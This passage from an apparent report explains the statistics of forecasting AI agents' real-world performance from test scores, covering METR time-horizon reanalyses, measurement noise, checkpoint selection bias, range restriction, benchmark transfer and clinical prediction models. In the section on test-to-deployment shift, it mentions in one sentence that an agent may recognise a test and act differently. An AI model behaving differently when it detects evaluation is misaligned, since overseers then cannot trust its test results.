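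The correction extrapolates a noisy trend beyond the available data. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. He couldn't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task's length at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

The table shows how the main changes affect Opus 4.6. (I.e. the same model and the same attempts, analysed differently. Figures marked "about" are rounded or worked back from percentages in Barry's note.)

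| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| SIMEX correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Barry points out that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published interval. Every row here does, but the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so few estimates would fall outside it. All four alternatives also lower the 50% horizon. If they are right, the error is partly bias, and the interval should move down rather than only widen.

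Another correction has the opposite effect and raises horizons. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when a person gives up after six hours, that may be evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

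### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their simpler version is

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × f(log t),

where α is the AI model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never go down. Barry had tried splines too, without success, but he had fitted one to each AI model separately. Sharing a single f across all 26 leaves far more data to determine its shape.

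The fuller version of their model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows outcomes to be correlated across repeated attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts turn out alike more often than METR's curve implies. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

The fitted f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon across that whole range. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

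To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

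It also raises a doubt about what the chart measures. When Nguyen and Fithian put the abilities α on METR's scale without converting them to human time through f, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line may therefore be a good estimate of general ability on these tasks but a poorer one of a length of time. This matters little to a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving. Forecasting which jobs an AI model can do requires the length of time, however, and f could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where there were no tasks to test it.

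### The critics and METR's own caveats

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic because a program scores them all, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

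METR concedes much of the first complaint, and had itself listed these differences from real work. It adds that developers train their models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so a test made of such tasks will tend to overstate performance elsewhere. (Code that passes an automatic test may still be code that a project's maintainers would reject.)

On the second, METR agrees that top engineers would be faster than the skilled professionals it hired, and says it mostly tried to be consistent. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time wouldn't change. This fits ErnestScribbler's results, in which the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time would be wrong, though, if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave harder tasks to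 better people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR. Kwa's note adds that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so consistently misjudging those times could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

Kwa also cautions that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work by itself, since AI usually finishes these tasks much faster than people do. Nor does a horizon of X hours mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than X hours, because AI still fails half of the tasks at the horizon, and some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR's data can't support an estimate of a 99% horizon. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 would put it at about 20 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the curve's assumed shape. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with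 far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% also takes 300 trials without a failure.

A horizon applies only to the kind of work in the test. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The published interval does not account for this difference. If the company's support staff need ten minutes for a typical request, the Opus 4.6 curve for software tasks gives a 93% chance of success. If handling requests on screen shortened the horizon by the same factor and left the slope unchanged, the chance would be between 45% and 59%.

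Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most concrete criticism, using the AI companies' own records. It estimates that AI can complete real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google, with an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two success rates, each placed at the middle of its time range, crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, so Naam's OpenAI figure looks reasonable.

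The size of the gap is less certain. Naam converted the newest models' horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using measured ones, and he compared horizons at 80%, where the choice of curve matters most. The human times also differ in kind, because METR's come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a factor of ten would leave roughly threefold and fourfold gaps, which are still far too large to use a METR horizon directly as a forecast for work inside a company.

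### The new task set of November 2026

By then METR had replaced the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the old test, 27 hours would have been at the upper limit of the data. The new set includes much longer tasks, which should help constrain the curve at long task lengths. Very long tasks are expensive to time, though, and if METR had to rely more on estimated lengths, the noise that Barry tried to correct will matter more.

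In a forecast, an error in the doubling time soon matters more than an error in the latest horizon. If the 27-hour estimate were double the true horizon, a prediction of when AI will reach a longer horizon would be 3.6 months too early. But over two years, doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 100, while doubling every seven months, the older long-run pace, multiplies it by 11. The shape of the trend can matter even more. Kwa mentions a well-known forecasting model in which one poorly measured parameter, which controls how growth speeds up, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

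The November report, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the fitted horizons. It also covers work that no program can grade. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Ratings like these don't yield a doubling time to extrapolate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

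## Predicting later performance from a score

The support company wants to forecast how many requests its new agent will solve next quarter. It can base the forecast on how its earlier agents' test scores related to their performance after release. Even if the new agent and its customers' requests resemble the earlier ones, the forecast depends on how noisy the scores were, how many past agents there are and how the company chose them.

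### How noise weakens a correlation

Researchers usually express predictive validity as the correlation between test scores and the criterion. Random error in either one lowers it, by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904. Write the test score X and the later success rate Y as true values plus random errors:

X = T + E and Y = U + F.

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, X and Y have the same covariance as T and U, but larger standard deviations. Reliability is true variance divided by observed variance, so each observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

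observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the test has a reliability of 0.64 and the recorded success rates have a reliability of 0.81. The company will then observe a correlation of 0.8 × √0.64 × √0.81 ≈ 0.58.

A correlation of 0.58 doesn't narrow a forecast much. Among agents with the same score, the standard deviation of outcomes is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation among all agents, where r is the correlation. Here that factor is 0.82, so the spread shrinks by only 18%. If past agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the rates of agents with identical test scores would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points. With no noise in either measure, the correlation would be 0.8 and the spread would shrink by 40%.

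A perfectly reliable test would raise the observed correlation to 0.72. Recording the outcome for longer would also raise it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the example of supermarket cashiers, whose speeds in two different weeks had an average correlation of 0.80, while four weeks of data combined had a reliability of 0.95.

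### When to correct for noise

Spearman's formula recovers the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. This correction is useful for learning how two traits are related. For example, a company that wants to know whether agents that are good with tools also tend to be honest doesn't want the answer to depend on the length of its two tests.

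The correction is wrong for a forecast from an observed score, because that score still contains measurement error. A company that used 0.8 instead of 0.58 would be forecasting as if it knew the agent's true score.

Personnel psychologists often correct for error in the criterion only and call the result *operational validity*. In the example it is 0.58/0.9, or 0.64. This is the right value if the company cares about the agent's long-run success rate, but 0.58 is the right one for forecasting the success rate it will record next quarter.

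The result also depends on the assumed reliability. For assessment centres, where employers watch candidates carry out work exercises, Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate of validity from 0.29 to 0.33 just by lowering the assumed reliability of supervisors' ratings from 0.60 to 0.46. A lower reliability produces a larger correction, so the higher of two reliability estimates is the more cautious choice.

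If a company fits a line to past agents' scores and outcomes, it doesn't need to correct the line for noise in the test, because it fitted the line to noisy scores. But the new agent's score has to be about as noisy as the old ones. If the company tested earlier agents on 200 tasks and the new one on 2,000, the old line would be too flat for the new agent's score.

### Regression to the mean and the best of many

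Noise also makes high scores too high on average. The best estimate of a true score is

expected true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average).

At a reliability of 0.7, a model that scores 10 points above average should score about 7 above average on a retest. High scores tend to include some good luck, which doesn't carry over to the retest, so this drop doesn't mean the model has got worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, retest scores for such a model have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 7.1 points around the expected score. Two standard deviations either side runs from about 7 points below average to 21 above.

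The average has to come from a group that the model belongs to. Pulling a new model's score towards the average of models from three years ago would probably make the estimate too low.

Picking the best of many scores makes the problem worse. Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as *checkpoints*, and may release the one that tests best. Suppose the company tests 20 checkpoints on the same 200 tasks, and their true success rates average 66% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. Suppose also that half of that error variance is common to all the checkpoints because they attempt the same tasks. The common error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint scores best. The remaining error, which can affect the ranking, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

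The 20 scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, and the reliability of the comparison is 4/9.1, or 0.44. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will score about 5.6 points above average. Its true success rate will be only about 2.5 points above average. The company would announce roughly 72% for a checkpoint that actually solves 68% or 69%.

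Releasing the top scorer is still sensible, since it has the highest expected success rate, but its winning score is a biased forecast. Testing it again on fresh tasks removes the bias.

When the tests differ in length, picking the checkpoint with the higher score can be a mistake. Suppose one checkpoint solves 75% of 50 tasks and another solves 73% of 1,000. If the tasks are unrelated and the average and spread are the same as before, the formula gives expected success rates of about 67% and 71%, so the company should pick the second.

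This effect may have appeared in a competition where 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers scored the agents on a public leaderboard and then on a hidden test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams on the planning track had a correlation of 0.69, and that hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. Scores would fall like this if teams had kept whichever version did best on the leaderboard, but also if the hidden tasks were harder, and the results don't separate the two explanations. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams its 95% interval ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so this is weak evidence of how well the public ranking predicted the hidden one.

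### A prediction interval for a new agent

Suppose the company has test scores x and later success rates y for n past agents and fits the line ŷ = a + bx. For a new agent with score x₀, the 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical distance of past agents from the line, calculated with n − 2 in the denominator, and x̄ is their average test score. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It is close to 1.96 when there are many past agents and larger when there are few, because s is then uncertain too.

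The 1 under the square root represents the new agent's deviation from the line, which no amount of past data can remove. The 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the new score is from the average.

Suppose s is 5 points, past test scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the new agent scores 8 points above their average. The table gives the margins on each side, in percentage points:

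| Past agents | Confidence interval for the line | Prediction interval for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±12 | ±20 |
| 10 | ±6 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±1.6 | ±10 |

The interval in the middle column leaves out the 1 under the square root, so it covers only the average outcome of agents with that score. With 100 past agents, it is about six times too narrow to forecast a single agent's outcome.

New AI models often score higher than all their predecessors. If the new agent scored 20 points above the average of the ten past agents, instead of 8, the prediction's margin of error would grow from 13 points to 17. Even this wider margin assumes that the relationship between score and later performance stays linear beyond the data.

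The formula also treats the past agents as unrelated. Agents built on the same family of models will probably miss the line in the same direction, just as the five late-parcel tasks tended to succeed or fail together. Suppose the ten agents come from two families of five, and the correlation between misses within a family is 0.6. By the design effect formula, the ten agents give an estimate of the line's height about as precise as three unrelated agents would give. The company would also underestimate s by about 14%, because agents from the same family miss the line by similar amounts, so the ten misses vary less than those of ten unrelated agents would.

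For an agent from a third family, the interval therefore needs to be wider than the formula gives. A practical check is to leave out one whole family at a time, fit the line to the others and see how badly it predicts the missing family. If the new agent belongs to a family the company already knows, past prediction errors for that family can improve the forecast.

### When only the best have outcomes

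The company released only the agents that tested well, so it has deployment results only for those. Their scores vary less than the scores of all the candidates, which lowers the correlation between score and later success. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

Suppose the correlation would be 0.58 across all candidates, but the company releases only the better-scoring half. The standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.60 of its original size, and the correlation falls to 0.39. The standard correction reverses this:

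full-range correlation = rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among the released agents and U is the standard deviation among all candidates divided by that among the released ones, here 1/0.60 = 1.67.

The correction is useful for judging how well the test screens candidates, because a manager who saw only the 0.39 might wrongly conclude that the test did this poorly. The company doesn't need the correction to forecast from a straight line fitted to the selected agents, because selecting purely by test score doesn't bias the line's slope, although the narrow range of scores makes the slope harder to estimate.

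### The dispute over hiring tests

The correction needs a value for U, and using a wrong value can be worse than leaving the correlation uncorrected. Personnel psychologists have argued about this since 2022. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. It gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51 and became a standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations.

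Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that such figures were often much too high. Few of the original studies reported the spread of scores among applicants, so reviewers had taken an average U from the studies that did and applied it to all of them. The studies that reported the spread had tested applicants, and employers may have used the scores to decide whom to hire.

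About 80% of the studies had instead tested people who already worked for the employer. These employees had been hired some other way, such as by interview, which narrowed the range of their test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores were correlated. If the correlation were 0.5 and the employer hired half the applicants, the standard deviation of the test scores would fall to 0.92 of its original size, compared with 0.60 if the employer had hired on the test itself. Applying the large correction to these studies inflated the validity estimate.

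The revised estimates mostly leave out the range correction, and some also draw on newer data:

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

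For cognitive ability, a validity of 0.51 would narrow the spread of job performance by 14%, and 0.31 narrows it by only 5%.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objected to dropping the correction. They saw no compelling evidence that restriction is smaller in studies of existing employees, and pointed out that restriction may still be present when a study lacks the applicants' standard deviation. They would estimate the missing figure from national data on applicants, adjusted downwards because applicants for any one job are more alike. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, took nearly the opposite view and called any use of corrected validities for selection a dubious practice.

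In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that they do favour correcting when the necessary information exists. They also noted that a 1984 review cited by Oh and colleagues actually found that cognitive tests had a higher average observed validity among existing employees (0.34) than among people hired partly on the test (0.26).

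The evidence on cognitive tests favours a small correction over either extreme. Hunter's analysis of a large US government data set put the employees' standard deviation at 0.67 of the applicants'. A later reanalysis of the same studies, with the adjustment for applicants to a single job, gives 0.86. With that ratio, the formula above would raise the validity from 0.31 to about 0.35, still far below 0.51. Sackett and colleagues found even less restriction in a newer set of studies of similar size.

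Even a correct average can be a poor guide for a particular employer. The validity of structured interviews varies so much between settings that Sackett and colleagues prefer to describe it as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, a range that covers the middle 80% of settings. Biographical questionnaires have a slightly lower average validity, but the low end of their range is higher (0.26 compared with 0.18), so a cautious employer might prefer them.

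An AI developer who uses a validity figure from another company's products faces the same uncertainty. Range restriction will also be common, because developers rarely deploy models that score poorly on tests.

### How well AI benchmarks predict other results

The hiring methods that did best in the revised table mostly test the work itself or knowledge specific to the job. AI benchmarks are often meant to measure something more general, such as "common sense", in the hope that it will carry over to many uses. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether it does in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, using 23 open-weight models from six families. They compared the models' scores on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, and on four revised versions, with their results on eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. The tasks included working out what a character falsely believes,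 recognising sarcasm and judging whether a story is physically possible.

The benchmarks predicted only a few of these tasks well. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. But a model's rank shifted by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task, and some correlations with a test of implied meaning were negative. Benchmarks about social situations predicted social tasks better than they predicted other tasks, but not clearly better than the other commonsense benchmarks did. The revised benchmarks, meant to fix flaws in the originals, predicted no better overall.

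A good benchmark score might just mean that the model is large and capable. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models and so many controls, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

They also predicted each model family's performance from the other five families, and measured the predictions by R², the share of variation they explain. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores to model size and the unrelated benchmarks as predictors raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on false beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the physical stories. R² stayed negative for sarcasm and for a task about emotions and intentions.

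Some of the weak results may come from noise in the criterion. The task about emotions and intentions had only 31 items, and Spearman's formula implies that even a perfect benchmark would correlate poorly with such a short test. But the models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and correlations would probably be lower among the similar models that a buyer chooses between, which is range restriction again. All eight tasks were also multiple-choice tests, so the study doesn't show how well the benchmarks predict performance in a product.

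Questionnaires about attitudes did worse. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. (One model couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks and dropped out.)

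The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that described women with many words like "warm".

Random measurement error can't explain the negative correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour, because it pulls a correlation towards zero and doesn't reverse its sign. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. The size of the negative correlation is uncertain because the study used 16 models and one task for each trait, but the questionnaires clearly can't replace tests of behaviour.

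The questionnaires would have passed some of the usual checks. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, much as they do in people, and most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many responses. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a scale validated on people doesn't stay valid for a language model just because the model can give plausible answers to it.

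Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores much better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, puts percentage scores on a log-odds scale, standardises them and predicts each missing one as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

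The u values describe the model and the v values describe the benchmark. The method fits both to the known scores, so two numbers per model capture how its strengths differ from its general level. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement comes from how the error was calculated, because each known score counts as a prediction with zero error. If ten of a model's 25 scores were known, ten of the 25 errors used to calculate the median would be zero.

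Choosing benchmarks by how well they predict other scores can make the prediction error look too small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict scores on all the others and got a median error of 3.9 points. They warn that they chose and tested the five on the same data, so the error for future models could be larger.

BenchPress could save a developer the cost of running dozens of benchmarks, but it only predicts scores on other benchmarks. Benchmarks may agree partly because they use similar tidy, automatically graded tasks, and because developers train for many of them at once. Neither reason applies to customer requests, such as one from someone who has lost an order number. To find out how well any of these scores predicts the share of requests solved, the company would have to add that share to the table for models it has already deployed.

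## Change of setting between test and deployment

Even a good record of how earlier agents did after release helps forecast next quarter only if next quarter resembles the past. Customers may bring a different mix of requests, such as more disputed refunds, or behave differently from the test's scripted customers. The company may connect the agent to different tools. The grader may count a request as solved when a refund goes through, while the company wants customers not to have to write in again. The agent may also recognise the test and act differently because of it.

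A new mix of requests is the easiest change to correct, because arithmetic is often enough. The others usually require new data.

### Reweighting the test

The earlier forecast of 56% is an example of *reweighting*, in which each kind of request counts according to its share of deployment instead of its share of the test:

forecast = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here w is the share of real requests that are of a given kind, and s is the success rate on that kind in the test. For the agent:

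| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of deployment | Success in test | Weight of one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed refunds | 2.5% | 30% | 20% | 12 |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 70% | 71.3% | 0.72 |

The last column is each kind of request's share of deployment divided by its share of the test. One disputed refund counts about 17 times as much as any other task, so the forecast depends heavily on the five disputed refunds in the test. If we ignore the families, the forecast's variance is the sum of w²s(1 − s)/n over the kinds of request, where n is the number of test tasks of each kind. The standard error is 5.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the raw score, and the five disputed refunds account for 85% of the variance.

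The company can avoid most of this by using the deployment mix to decide how many tasks of each type to test. For a fixed total number of tasks, the variance is smallest when the number of each type, n, is proportional to w√(s(1 − s)), where w is that type's share of deployment tasks and s is its success rate. A test of 200 tasks, with 55 disputed refunds and 145 other tasks, would have a standard error of 3.1 points.

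Reweighting assumes that the agent does as well on each kind of request in deployment as in the test. If real disputes involve longer arguments than those in the test, 20% is too high, and no choice of weights will correct it. Splitting disputes by length or by amount would make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer tasks in each category.

The method fails completely when the test has no cases of a kind that deployment contains. Suppose the company starts letting customers send photos of damaged goods, and these make up 10% of requests. The test has no photos, so the weight for them would be 10% divided by zero. If the other requests keep the same mix, the agent will solve

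0.90 × 55.9% + 0.10 × (success rate on photos),

which could be anything from 50% to 60%. Adding more tasks of the old kinds won't narrow that range.

A gap like this matters far more when the misbehaviour is rare. If the agent invents a returns policy in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and 2% of conversations are of an untested kind, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%.

### Moving a prediction model to a new hospital

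Hospitals have long faced the same problem, because they often use risk models that someone else developed on other patients. A risk model is a formula that turns a patient's data into a probability, such as the chance of dying after surgery. *Discrimination* is how well the model separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

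A model's calibration can worsen even when its discrimination holds steady. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the prediction was about 2.7 times the actual rate.

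*Recalibration* fixes this kind of error. In its common form, an analyst takes outcomes from the new setting and fits

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the old forecast and q the new one. The constant a moves all forecasts up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. With b = 1, EuroSCORE's final figures imply an a of roughly −1.05, which turns a forecast of 20% into one of about 8%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so recalibration leaves the AUC exactly where it was.

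The support company could do the same with a program that predicts which requests the agent will fail. However, Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model in a new place requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The company could collect that many failures from a few hundred requests, but it would need 100,000 to 200,000 conversations to collect that many cases of a misbehaviour that occurs in 0.1% of them.

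Counts of outcomes also need a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes US crash reports for automated vehicles, which list crashes but not the distance driven. A company with more cars on the road will therefore tend to report more crashes, even if its cars are no less safe. A count of customer complaints has the same flaw because it omits how much the system was used.

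### The Epic sepsis model

Poor discrimination is harder to repair. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

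In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients, the model caught only 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

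The definition of sepsis had changed as well as the patients, which may account for some of the gap. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

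Epic has since released a second version, which performs better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a cut-off score of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied the higher cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected. The AUCs exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available.

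### Why some models transfer and others don't

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, had unusually good data for testing transfer. They took 1,513 patients from five schizophrenia drug trials that used the same symptom scale, and tried to predict from 217 variables who would be in remission after four weeks. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for guessing:

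| Patients used for the check | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients used to fit the model | 0.72 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from one trial, with a model fitted to the other four | 0.54 |

Only 3 of the 20 pairings between trials beat chance. Holding out part of the data, the usual safeguard, revealed only some of the problem, because the held-out patients came from the same clinics and followed the same protocol. Any random split of the company's 200 tasks has the same weakness.

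Other models have transferred. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, also predicted remission in schizophrenia, training one model on a trial of people with established illness and another on a trial of people in their first episode. Each model had a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 when tested on the other trial, even though 30.5% of patients were in remission at three months in the first trial and 67.8% in the second. Calibration was only moderate. A Dutch study, *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, found AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 both within and between three care organisations, though all three provided the same type of care in the same country.

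Some models rely on features of the setting without anyone noticing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a program that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched on factors such as the scanner model and how urgently the doctor had ordered the scan. Most of the program's apparent skill came from associations between types of patient and types of scan.

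Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a prediction model once and for all, since patients and measurement methods vary between places and change over time. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If support staff step in whenever a program flags a request as likely to fail, fewer flagged requests will fail, and the program will appear to overestimate the risk of failure.

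Validating a model in more places can improve forecasts of how it will perform in a new one, because the results show how much its performance varies. One model of deaths from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients, predicted too many deaths on average, with 0.65 observed for each one expected. The 95% prediction interval for that ratio in a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital about to adopt the model would learn more from that interval than from the average.

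### Different users and tools

Patients don't argue with a risk formula, but customers do argue with an agent, and what they write affects what it does next. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A test of M with S and C fixed can't show how B will change when they do. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, they gave three models instructions to help users check their answers. The instructions raised one model's rating to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. This is the model–scaffold interaction again, so an effect measured on the old agent may not carry over to a new one.

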